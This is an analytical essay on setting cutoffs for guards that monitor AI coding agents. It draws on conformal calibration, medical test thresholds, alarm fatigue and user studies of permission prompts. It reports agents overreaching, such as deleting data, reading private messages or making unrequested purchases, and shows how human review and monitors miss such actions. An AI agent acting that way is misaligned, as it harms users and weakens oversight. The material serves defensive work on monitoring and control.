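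The 5% is also an average over all the sets of harmful actions that the operator might have collected. With a set of 99 actions, the true miss rate of the resulting cutoff could plausibly be from about 2% to 10%. An operator who needs more certainty has to collect more examples or aim for a miss rate below the required one.

The rule blocks everything if there are too few harmful examples. When δ is less than 1 / (n + 1), the position rounds down to zero, and no score is low enough to pass. A 5% target needs at least 19 harmful examples, a 1% target needs 99 and a 0.1% target needs 999. Anthropic's 52 examples of overeager actions could support a target of about 2% at best, and the cutoff would be the lowest score among them, so a single mislabelled example could set it.

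Ray tested 23 models as guards on 97 ordinary requests and 35 attackers' goals from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Each calibration set had only about 17 harmful examples, so at a 5% target miss rate every model blocked everything. At 10%, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the harmful items but also blocked 78% of the harmless ones. The items were hard to judge because they were bare instructions without the context of a session. The method sets the miss rate, but the number of false blocks depends on the quality of the guard. On a smaller set of 60 labelled tool calls, also with a 10% target, a model with an AUC of 0.92 blocked 58% of the harmless calls and one with an AUC of 0.98 blocked 3%.

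The same procedure can use harmless actions to limit false blocks instead. *ConformalGuard* does this for individual items, and *DreamGuard* (2026) does it for whole agent sessions, using the highest score each safe session reached. Harmless examples are plentiful, and 249 are enough for a false-block target of 0.4%. This version doesn't guarantee a limit on missed harms, but an operator with both harmful and harmless examples can calculate both cutoffs. If the highest cutoff that keeps misses to 5% is below the lowest cutoff that keeps false blocks to 0.4%, no cutoff on that guard's score can meet both targets.

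## When to ask for a second opinion instead of blocking

When no single cutoff keeps both kinds of error low enough, the guard can gather more evidence before deciding by running a slower model, looking up a fact or asking a person. Each check takes time and is sometimes wrong. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* gives two thresholds for deciding when a test is worth running. For a guard, the testing threshold becomes the lower cutoff, below which the action runs, and the test-treatment threshold becomes the upper cutoff, above which the guard blocks it. If the probability falls between them, the guard runs a check and follows the result.

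### Deriving the two cutoffs

A check's catch rate, s, is the share of harmful actions it flags, and its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless actions it flags. Its cost, r, covers computation, delay and anyone's time, and is incurred whatever the result. As before, p is the probability of harm, C is the cost of a false block, and L is the loss that a correct block averts.

Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, compares the average costs of the three options. For a guard they are:

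Let the action run: pL

Block it: (1 − p)C

Check first: p(1 − s)L + (1 − p)fC + r

The cost of checking consists of the harmful actions the check misses, the harmless ones it stops, and the check itself. At the lower cutoff, letting the action run costs the same as checking:

pL = p(1 − s)L + (1 − p)fC + r

psL = (1 − p)fC + r

lower cutoff = (fC + r) / (fC + sL)

At the upper cutoff, blocking costs the same as checking:

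(1 − p)C = p(1 − s)L + (1 − p)fC + r

(1 − p)(1 − f)C = p(1 − s)L + r

upper cutoff = ((1 − f)C − r) / ((1 − f)C + (1 − s)L)

Suppose a false block counts as a loss of 1 and a missed harm as a loss of 99, so the single cutoff would be 1%. An attentive reviewer catches 90% of harmful actions and stops 3% of harmless ones, and each consultation adds a loss of 0.1. If a false block costs $2, a consultation costs 20 cents, or ten seconds of someone paid $72 an hour. Consulting the reviewer is the best choice when the probability of harm is between a lower cutoff of 0.13 / 89.13, or about 0.15%, and an upper cutoff of 0.87 / 10.87, or about 8%.

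For an action with a 1% probability of harm, running it and blocking it both have an expected loss of 0.99, while asking for a second opinion has an expected loss of 0.23. Outside the band, a second opinion doesn't reduce the expected loss enough to be worth requesting. If an action has a 20% probability of harm and the reviewer approves it, the probability falls only to 2.5%, which is still above 1%, so the guard should block it anyway. If the probability is 0.01% and the reviewer objects, it rises only to 0.3%, which is still below 1%, so the action should still run.

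In the recalibration example, a guard had 9,000 actions with a true risk of 0.1%, 800 at 2% and 200 at 14%. With these two cutoffs, the guard would run the 9,000, ask about the 800 and block the 200. But no reviewer would stay attentive through 800 questions.

### When a check is not worth running

Changing one property of the reviewer at a time shows what each contributes:

| Reviewer | s | f | r | Ask between |
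|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.15% and 8.0% |
| Free to consult | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03% and 8.9% |
| Six times as costly | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0.71% and 3.4% |
| Misses more harm | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.22% and 2.1% |
| Raises more false alarms | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.45% and 5.7% |
| Nine times as costly | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.9 | Never |

A check that takes more time or resources narrows the band from both ends, raising the lower cutoff and lowering the upper one. The guard spends those resources on every check, even when the result only confirms what it would have done anyway, which happens most often when the action is very likely to be safe or very likely to be harmful. A check that misses more harm mainly lowers the upper cutoff, because its approval is weaker evidence of safety. A check with more false alarms mainly raises the lower cutoff, because its objection is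 weaker evidence of harm.

Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, show that a check is most valuable exactly at the single cutoff, C / (C + L), where running and blocking are equally good. In the notation used here, its value there is:

(s − f) × CL / (C + L) − r

If this is negative, the band disappears and the guard should go back to the single cutoff. In the example, that happens when the loss from consulting the reviewer exceeds about 0.86.

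When a missed harm is much worse than a false block, CL / (C + L) is just under C. A check that costs as much as a false block is therefore never worth running, however dangerous the action. This matters for agents because their false blocks are usually cheap. If interrupting a developer and a false block each cost $2, the guard should block the doubtful action and let the agent try another way. Asking makes more sense when a false block is expensive. In the overnight run priced earlier, a false block cost $300 and a missed harm $200. If paging an engineer with the same accuracy costs $20, the guard should ask when the probability of harm is between about 15% and 87%.

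Most actions should fall below the lower cutoff, as Böttcher and Felder find most cases do in prostate cancer testing. The tests are worthwhile only if the probability of cancer is between about 10% and 50%, assuming a typical view of how harmful a needless biopsy is. For German men, the ten-year probability is 6.7% even at age 75.

### Checks available to a guard

One such check is auto mode's second stage, whose accuracy can be calculated from Anthropic's published error rates. The first stage flags 93.4% of real overeager actions and the two stages together block 83%, so the second stage catches 83 / 93.4, or 89%, of the harmful actions it reviews. The first stage also flags 8.5% of harmless actions and the two stages together block 0.4%, so the second stage wrongly blocks 0.4 / 8.5, or about 5%, of the harmless actions it reviews.

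If each run costs a cent, a false block costs $2 and a missed harm costs 99 times as much as a false block, the second stage is worth running when an action's probability of being harmful is between about 0.06% and 8%. With 20 harmful actions in 10,000, a flagged action has about a 2% chance of being harmful, well inside that range. But if the action could destroy a database and the loss would be 100,000 times that of a false block, the upper cutoff falls below 0.01%, and the guard should block as soon as the first stage flags the action. An operator could therefore reserve the second stage for actions whose possible losses are moderate. The 89% catch rate rests on about 49 flagged cases, and the true rate could plausibly be between 77% and 95%, so the 8% cutoff could be anywhere from 4% to 16%.

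Looking up a fact can take less compute than running a model and be more reliable. Before the agent discards all uncommitted changes, the guard can check whether there are any. If there are none, the command can't destroy any, so the lookup misses no harmful commands (s = 1). This puts the upper cutoff close to 100%, so the lookup is worthwhile even when the guard's estimated probability of harm is very high. Its weakness is false alarms, because developers often discard changes on purpose.

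A person can settle those cases, but the lookup should come first. Böttcher and Felder show that when a positive verdict requires two positive tests, the order of the tests affects only the cost. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 resets would destroy wanted work, and another 294 would harmlessly discard changes the user meant to discard. A lookup costs one cent and a question to the user costs $1. Looking first costs $10 for the lookups and $314 for questions about the resets that would discard changes, or $324 in total. Asking first costs more than $1,000. OpenAI reports that Codex's reviewer rarely uses its own read-only checks.

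A dry run prints what a command would change without changing anything. For the command that deletes old branches, it would list the branches, and one with a colleague's commits from yesterday would stand out. It wouldn't show whether the user meant to delete the copies on the server. The list may also be out of date by the time the real command runs.

Only the user can say what "old branches" meant, but asking usually interrupts work more than any other check. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. Sometimes nobody is available to ask. For example, when auto mode reaches its limit on denials in a session without a user interface, the software ends the process.

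Evidence from medicine suggests that a cheap check can replace many expensive ones. In *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza*, Cai, Ebell and colleagues (2022) gave 202 American clinicians invented remote consultations with patients who might have flu. At first the only check was an office visit, and clinicians began to ask for one at about a 24% chance of flu. In an earlier American sample, where the check was a quick test in the office, the threshold was about 5%. The researchers then gave the clinicians a calculated probability that included the result of a $20 home test. The share of patients called in fell from 41% to 20%, while the thresholds hardly changed. The home test probably explains only part of the fall, because the clinicians had tended to overestimate the chance of flu and the calculated probability corrected this.

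### Two models with the same blind spots

Böttcher and Felder assume in their formulas for combining tests that the tests make errors independently, but they acknowledge that real results may be correlated. Two language models are likely to make correlated errors, especially if both receive the same information. For example, if the text given to both stages of auto mode doesn't show who owns a job that the agent wants to cancel, the second stage can't find out by reasoning for longer.

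Suppose two models each flag 90% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones, and the guard blocks only what both flag. Out of 10,000 harmless actions, the first model flags 500. If the models' errors are independent, the second also flags 25 of these and releases 475. But if both models tend to misjudge the same odd-looking commands, the second might flag 300 and release only 200. Its false-alarm rate on the actions it reviews would then be 60%, although its overall rate would still be 5%. Even if it caught 95% of the harmful actions it reviewed, the difference between its detection and false-alarm rates, s − f, would fall from 0.85 to 0.35. With the losses from the reviewer example, this would reduce the second check's greatest possible value by two-thirds.

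To measure what a second check adds, an operator should collect actions that the first guard flagged, label them, and calculate s and f on those actions alone, as the formulas require. If both guards produce scores, the operator can also compare the accuracy of each score alone with that of the two combined, using cases that were not used to fit the combination.

In Kudum and colleagues' code-review study, combining two opinions was about as accurate as using the better one alone. Adding the three weaker reviewers' scores to the monitor's didn't improve on the monitor alone. GPT-5.5 was better than the monitor, and combining the two lowered the Brier score only from 0.2216, for GPT-5.5 alone, to 0.2199, a difference that could be due to chance.

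The monitor's warning card is a weak check, so its band is narrow. On the test patches, it flagged 54.5% of the bad ones and 35% of the good ones. With C = 1, L = 99 and r = 0.1, a check with those rates is worth running only when the probability that a patch is bad is between about 0.8% and 1.2%. On one of the two smaller calibration sets, the card flagged 49% of the bad patches and 44% of the good ones, and a check with those rates is never worth running at the same values of C, L and r.

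The operator has to run the second check on a sample of allowed actions to find harm that the first guard missed. The second check will find less of this harm if it shares the first guard's blind spots. If the first guard misses 10 of 100 harmful actions, an independent check with a 90% catch rate would find nine of them, but a check that lacks the same facts as the first guard might find only one or two.

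### Chow's rule and learning to defer

Research on pattern recognition led to a similar rule for systems that may reject a case instead of classifying it. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), by Chow, gives the best such rule, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states it for two classes. If the loss is 1 for an error and c for a rejection, the system should reject any case whose probability of being positive is between c and 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it rejects cases with probabilities between 20% and 80%.

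Pauker and Kassirer's model gives the same answer if both errors have a loss of 1 and the check is perfect (s = 1, f = 0 and r = c). *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) extends Chow's approach to errors with unequal losses, which makes the two thresholds asymmetrical. With the losses in the reviewer example, a perfect check would be worth running when the probability of harm is between about 0.1% and 90%. For the reviewer who misses a tenth of harmful actions, the upper limit is 8%. A designer who assumes that reviewers are always right would therefore send them many actions that the guard should block.

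With two cutoffs, the guard's probabilities need to be accurate near both, which means around 0.15% and 8% with the reviewer from the example. Small errors around 1% no longer matter, because the guard asks for a second opinion either way.

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every rejection, whereas learning to defer accounts for an expert who makes mistakes and may be better at some cases than others. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier together with the rule that decides which cases go to the expert. Their method can put less weight on examples the expert gets right, so that training focuses on those the expert gets wrong.

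*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) argues that a system should defer an ambiguous case only when the ambiguity favours the expert. A user can easily explain which branches they meant, but may be no better than the guard at judging a long encoded script. A guard that uses one average catch rate for the user would ask the user about both, so the operator should estimate s and f separately for each class of action, as with the costs and base rates.

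In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), the system chooses both an expert and any extra information to obtain for them. An expert who is a poor choice alone can become the best one if the information reduces their expected errors enough to justify obtaining it. A guard, for example, might attach the output of a dry run to its question. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) treats requesting an expert's answer and accepting it as separate decisions, so the system can learn to correct the answer. Both methods learn from cases with known outcomes, so the two formulas are more realistic when there are only a few dozen harmful examples.

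### Why physicians rarely calculate these cutoffs

One objection is that physicians have had this model since 1980 and hardly use it. In 1986, Eraker, Eeckhoudt and Vanbutsele were among those who offered them a computer program for the calculation. Djulbegovic and colleagues reported in 2018 that clinicians still didn't use the model widely at the bedside, partly because the calculated thresholds seemed implausible.

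Physicians' own treatment thresholds can be much higher than calculated ones. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed five studies of tuberculosis. Calculated thresholds were around 2% to 3%, while most physicians said they wouldn't treat below 20% to 50%. One explanation is regret, since clinicians seem to consider a death caused by needless treatment worse than a death from untreated disease. In a study of 28 health workers in Rwanda, including regret and cost raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, but the workers' own threshold was 52.5%.

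Physicians do respond to the stakes, though. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, 41 participants were more willing to treat when the benefit was larger relative to the harm, as any threshold model predicts. A model that combines calculation with intuition and regret described their choices best, and Pauker and Kassirer's threshold model described them least well. Scarffe, Coates and colleagues (2024), in *Decision threshold models in medical decision making*, found that regret theory was the most common theory in research on alternatives to the standard model.

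Surveys with invented patients show how much the thresholds vary:

| Condition | Clinicians | Test above | Treat without testing above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, office test | American | 4.5% | 55% |
| Influenza, office test | Swiss | 32% | 68% |
| Influenza, office visit as the test | American | 24% | 63% |
| Acute coronary syndrome | American | 3.8% | 76% |
| Acute coronary syndrome | Swiss | 0.7% | 58% |
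| Pneumonia | American and Swiss | 9.5% | 43% |

*A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds* provides the influenza and coronary figures for office practice and suggests that differences between the two health systems may explain the gaps. The pneumonia figures come from a separate study by Ebell and others. Clinicians in that study who had access to X-rays required a higher probability before they treated without testing, as the model predicts when a better test is available.

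Severity can matter even more than nationality. De Rooij and colleagues describe a South African study of hospital patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis, in which doctors' choices implied a treatment threshold of 79.6% for stable patients and 3.4% for unstable ones. Combining these thresholds with the accuracy of a rapid genetic test gives a testing band of 8.2% to 97% for stable patients and 0.08% to 23% for unstable ones.

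Physicians are reluctant to do the arithmetic, but a guard can apply both formulas to every action. Physicians' doubts about the results deserve more attention, because people who find a calculated cutoff absurd may know of a downside that the calculation leaves out. If engineers object to blocking at a 1% probability of harm, the operator should ask what problems a false block causes them. For example, each false block may make a developer slightly more likely to switch the guard off, and C should include that risk.

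## Alarm fatigue and the number of alerts people can handle

The formulas for the two cutoffs treat the reviewer's catch rate as fixed, whether the guard sends one alert a day or 800. But reviewers pay less attention as alerts pile up, especially when most are false. Hospitals call this alarm fatigue and have studied it for decades because doctors and nurses dismiss most of their software's warnings. Many programmers now treat coding agents' permission prompts much the same way.

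### How hospital staff respond to alerts

When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, software checks the order for allergies, overdoses and dangerous combinations. If it finds a problem, it displays an alert, which the doctor can usually override. Doctors overrode 49% to 96% of these alerts in the studies that van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues reviewed in *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (2006). Later papers report similar rates. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts about drug interactions, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* also cites override rates above 90%.

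Doctors can be right to override an alert. The full review, in van der Sijs's thesis *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2009), covers 17 papers. Two of them checked whether the alerts were justified, and found that 36.5% and 39% were false. In one of the two, reviewers agreed with 95.6% of the doctors' decisions to override valid alerts. But at van der Sijs's own hospital, in Rotterdam, doctors admitted that they often overrode alerts without reading them. A doctor who does that will also be right most of the time, so you can't tell from a high override rate whether doctors are using good judgement or not paying attention.

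The monitors beside intensive care beds produce far more alarms. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded all 2,558,760 alarms for 461 adults in five units in San Francisco over 31 days. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. Even true alarms often required no action. Of the 168 that correctly detected ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to warrant treatment. The study didn't record how staff responded, so it can't show how many real emergencies they missed. It does cite a patient who died in 2010 after repeated low-heart-rate alarms that nobody on the unit recalled hearing.

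Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The records included about 1.3 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. Clinicians typically accepted about a fifth of the reminders and less than 1% of the drug alerts. Those who received one more reminder per visit, on average, were 30% less likely to accept a reminder. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time had an 88% chance of overriding a repeat. The study was observational, and clinicians with more reminders may have had patients for whom the advice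 was less suitable.

### Too many alerts, or too many false ones

One explanation for these results is overload. People have limited time and attention, so each extra alert leaves less for the others, even if every alert is accurate. The other explanation is learned distrust. People notice that most alerts are false, and they come to respond to about the same share of alerts as have been correct in the past.

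Overload and distrust should respond differently to the same changes. Dropping half of the alerts at random would help an overloaded reviewer, but it wouldn't reduce distrust because the share of false alerts would stay the same. Replacing false alerts with an equal number of true ones would reduce distrust but not the workload. Rest should restore an overloaded reviewer's attention but do little for distrust.

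Ancker and colleagues found some support for each explanation. Acceptance fell as the number of reminders per visit rose, which fits overload, although clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders. Acceptance also fell with repeated reminders, which fits distrust if repeats are mostly uninformative, as the researchers assume. To test whether people simply get used to an alert, they followed six new reminders from the month each appeared. Only one showed an early peak followed by a decline, and it was a flu vaccine reminder, which becomes less relevant as the season goes on.

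The clearest evidence for overload comes from a randomised trial, cited by Ancker and colleagues, in which health workers received public health messages by email, fax or text. Each additional message per week reduced the odds of remembering a message's content by 41%, although the messages weren't false alarms. The evidence for distrust is more ambiguous. In *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care*, the odds that a clinician would accept an interaction alert were 97% lower if the patient had already taken the drug. Clinicians may have distrusted a familiar alert, or they may have sensibly inferred that the patient tolerated the combination. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, quotes one participant who distrusted the hospital's alerts without being overloaded by them: "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue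 involved there".

Distrust is a particular problem for a guard with two cutoffs. With the attentive reviewer from the previous section, the guard asks whenever the probability of harm is between about 0.15% and 8%. If a typical question concerns an action with a 2% probability of harm, 49 out of 50 questions are about harmless actions. The formulas assume that the reviewer is still paying attention at the fiftieth question. But if people respond to alerts only as often as past alerts have been right, the reviewer will end up approving almost everything, even if the cutoffs are perfectly chosen.

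### What hospitals have tried

Hospitals can try to reduce alert fatigue by removing alerts that are rarely useful. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where the share of alerts that pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86% after it removed irrelevant ones. The pharmacists may not have become more attentive, though. Suppose they accept seven of every 100 alerts, and the hospital removes 50 that they always override. They then accept seven of the remaining 50, so the override rate falls from 93% to 86% even though they respond to those alerts exactly as before. It can also be hard to agree on which alerts to remove. Van der Sijs asked doctors and hospital pharmacists about 24 frequently overridden drug interaction alerts and found limited opportunities to turn them off safely.

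Hospitals can also make serious alerts harder to dismiss than minor ones. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports results for three levels at one hospital:

| Alert level | Alerts | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

Reminders made up 42% of the alerts and stopped almost nothing, so the hospital would probably have lost little by recording them silently. But the levels covered different kinds of error, so the table doesn't show how doctors would respond if the same alert moved up a level. Labels alone may lead doctors to override more alerts. When van der Sijs added the level of seriousness to the text of alerts, doctors were better informed but overrode more of them.

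A third approach is to show alerts only for drug combinations that patients' records indicate are harmful. Chazard, Boudry and colleagues (2021), in *Towards The Automated, Empirical Filtering of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, examined 4,047 hospital stays in France, Denmark and Bulgaria in which patients took warfarin or a related blood thinner. They tested 100 rules, each predicting that starting or stopping a second drug would make the blood clot too slowly or too readily. None was associated with a significantly higher risk, and 39 were associated with a lower one. The researchers don't conclude that the pharmacology is wrong, since doctors who know about an interaction can adjust the dose or test the patient's blood more often, which would keep the harm out of the records.

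An operator who filters a guard's alerts by past harm could make the same mistake. Force pushes might show no past harm because reviewers stopped the dangerous ones, and removing the alert would then remove that protection. Chazard and colleagues also didn't test whether their filter would reduce the number of alerts or help patients.

Some of the best response rates come from small numbers of specific alerts. Smith, Lanham and colleagues (2024), in *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, ran a nine-month pilot at the University of Michigan with alerts about wrong doses of two blood thinners. Prescribers received an average of 1.8 alerts each. Of these alerts, 6.6% were false and 34.2% led to a changed prescription. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, doctors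 accepted 63% of alerts based on patients' genetic tests. The annual rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024, so doctors didn't become less responsive over time. But even at Michigan, where alerts were rare and mostly accurate, prescribers left about two-thirds of the flagged prescriptions unchanged.

It is less certain whether patients benefit. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, 58 of which found that alerts improved prescribing. Only about ten measured patient outcomes. Seven of those found a benefit, such as fewer falls or a shorter stay, and one found more surgical infections. Most of the 69 studies failed the reviewers' quality criteria, and the better designs gave less favourable results. Prescribing improved in 8 of 13 randomised trials, compared with 50 of 56 other studies. One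 of the 13 was the warfarin trial that ended early because its block delayed necessary treatment. The review covers the effect of adding alerts, so it doesn't show whether a hospital's patients would be better off with fewer.

### What people do with an agent's prompts

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed before starting work. Anthropic considers this a sign that many users approve commands by reflex. The approval rate isn't enough to show this, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly every command were harmless. Users may also reject a safe plan because they would prefer a different design. Measuring users' attention requires checking how often they reject commands known to be dangerous.

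Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode. Its published counts imply this table:

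| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89% for auto mode. Having them review everything auto mode allowed would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they refused just six of the 116 dangerous commands it missed. Letting them overrule its blocks would have cut the catch rate to 13%.

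Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. This suggests that testers' attention faded, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who click quickly may get through more prompts, so the late group may have been less careful from the start. The decline is also consistent with both overload and distrust, because testers in the late group had already seen many prompts, presumably almost all harmless.

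The 13.6% figure may underestimate the rate in ordinary work, because the testers used an artificial workspace with nothing of their own at risk, and people are probably more careful with their own files. But the figure could also be too high, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous and real ones are often subtler. The company that sells auto mode also designed the comparison. A fair replication would use people's own projects, plant several dangerous commands per person at random times, and vary the number of prompts separately from the share that are dangerous.

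People did much better in an experiment where dangerous actions were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the user's request. Participants who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. For a second group, a model handled eight actions automatically and left ten prompts, seven of them about overreach, and this group blocked 53.9%. A third group set its own rules in advance, saw an average of about 11 prompts and blocked only 40%, mostly because people chose to be asked about the overreaching actions and then approved them.

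Participants didn't scrutinize prompts more closely when there were fewer of them or when a larger share deserved a refusal. The study took about 11 minutes, which may be too short for overload or distrust to develop. Some participants may also have welcomed actions they hadn't requested. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, for example. The result for the third group is less certain than the others because Yan recruited some of its members later, without random assignment.

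Survey evidence suggests that developers who are generally careful still approve some actions carelessly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was still 61%. Reviewing code can't replace reviewing actions, because an agent can delete a database or read a password without leaving any trace in the code. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, as did those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%, against 43% of the others). The sample wasn't representative, and the habits were self-reported.

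### When people switch the protection off

Some users respond to too many prompts by turning them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic puts the share who allowed every shell command at 5%. Another 43% allowed every command that begins with the name of an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python script can do almost anything. Sixty-two percent of users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

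Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal users had the same Python rule. One configuration file let Codex launch another Codex with no restrictions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports involving agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. These were reports of problems, so they can't show how often automatic approval leads to problems.

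Hospital staff do the same. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found that 30 of 48 studies of alerts reported mainly negative effects. In some cases, hospitals turned the alarms off to reduce the burden on nurses.

A guard can't stop harmful actions in sessions where users have turned it off. If a strict guard catches 90% of harmful actions but a third of users disable it, it stops 60% overall, assuming that their agents are as risky as everyone else's. A milder guard that catches 80% and is disabled by only 5% of users stops 76%. An operator who tests the guards only in sessions where they are running will see catch rates of 90% and 80%, and will wrongly choose the strict one.

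Broad rules also stay in force after the annoyance that led the user to create them has passed. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that choosing to always allow something silently widens what the agent may do later. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A guard that lowered its estimate of harm each time the user approved a similar command could therefore underestimate the harm because the user had approved commands without paying attention.

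### Fatigue in the two-cutoff model

The model represents fatigue through s, the reviewer's catch rate. The other values can stay the same: a false block costs 1, a missed harm costs 99, a question costs 0.1, and the reviewer stops 3% of harmless actions. That last figure is consistent with Claude Code users rejecting 3% of permission prompts. The final column shows how much a question saves on average when the probability of harm is 1%, where a second opinion is most valuable. It assumes a false block costs $2.

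| Reviewer's catch rate | Ask between | Greatest saving per question |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.15% and 8.0% | $1.52 |
| 60% | 0.22% and 2.1% | $0.93 |
| 17% (testers early on) | 0.77% and 1.05% | $0.08 |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 0.96% and 1.01% | $0.01 |
| 5% (testers after 50 prompts) | Never | None |

At a catch rate of 13.6%, asking is worthwhile only in a range of harm probabilities so narrow that no guard could reliably tell which actions fall inside it. The range disappears if the catch rate is 13.1%, a difference well within the study's sampling error. Even if tired reviewers never stopped a harmless action, the range at 13.6% would still be narrow, from about 0.74% to 1.04%.

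As with other checks, asking a tired reviewer makes more sense when a false block does more harm. If that harm were 10 instead of 1, even a reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions would be worth asking when the probability that an action is harmful is between about 2.9% and 10%.

Turan used the 125 difficult actions described earlier to simulate what happens when the guard's questions tire the reviewer. The reviewer caught every dangerous action until the number of reviews reached a fixed capacity. The reviewer's reliability then fell by two percentage points with each further review until it reached 20%.

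| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating every action was less safe than escalating 64% to 72% of actions, because routine questions used up the reviewer's attention, leaving less for dangerous actions. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. With a reviewer who never tired, escalating everything would have let no dangerous actions through. The curve also models only the effect of the number of questions, so the simulated reviewer tires equally fast whether they are about harmless or dangerous actions. The guard could not block actions, so it had to allow whatever it didn't escalate. Once the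 reviewer is tired, blocking some actions outright is a better option for a guard that can do so.

### Setting an alert budget

The recalibration example had 800 actions with a 2% probability of harm, which is between the two cutoffs for an attentive reviewer. Suppose one person reviews them all in a day. That person catches 90% of harmful actions at first and loses 0.25 percentage points with each question, down to a minimum of 5%. The testers' catch rate fell about as fast but started much lower.

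Since 2% is above the single cutoff of 1%, the alternative to asking is blocking, which has an average cost of 0.98. Asking costs 1.98 × (1 − s) + 0.13. That is about 0.33 for the first question, so it saves 0.65. The saving shrinks as the reviewer tires, and it reaches zero after about 130 questions, when the catch rate has fallen to 57%. With a false block at $2, the totals are:

| Policy | Expected cost |
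|---|---|
| Block all 800 | $1,568 |
| Ask about 130, then block the rest | About $1,480 |
| Ask about all 800 | About $2,640 |

The reviewer's budget is therefore about 130 questions a day. Going far over it is much worse than never asking at all.

When actions differ, a simple limit would spend the reviewer's attention on whichever questions happened to come first. To save some for more valuable questions, the operator can charge each alert for the attention it takes from later ones:

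attention charge = later alerts × share of them that are harmful × L × fall in catch rate per alert

If 50 more alerts are expected and 2% of them concern harmful actions, the charge is 50 × 0.02 × 99 × 0.0025, or about 0.25. Adding this to the existing 0.1 penalty for asking a question narrows the range in which the guard asks from 0.15%–8% to about 0.42%–5.7%. Below that range the action runs, and above it the guard blocks without asking. A narrower range produces fewer later alerts, which lowers the charge, so the operator has to repeat the calculation until the range and the charge are consistent. The charge also falls during the day as fewer alerts remain, reaching zero at the last one.

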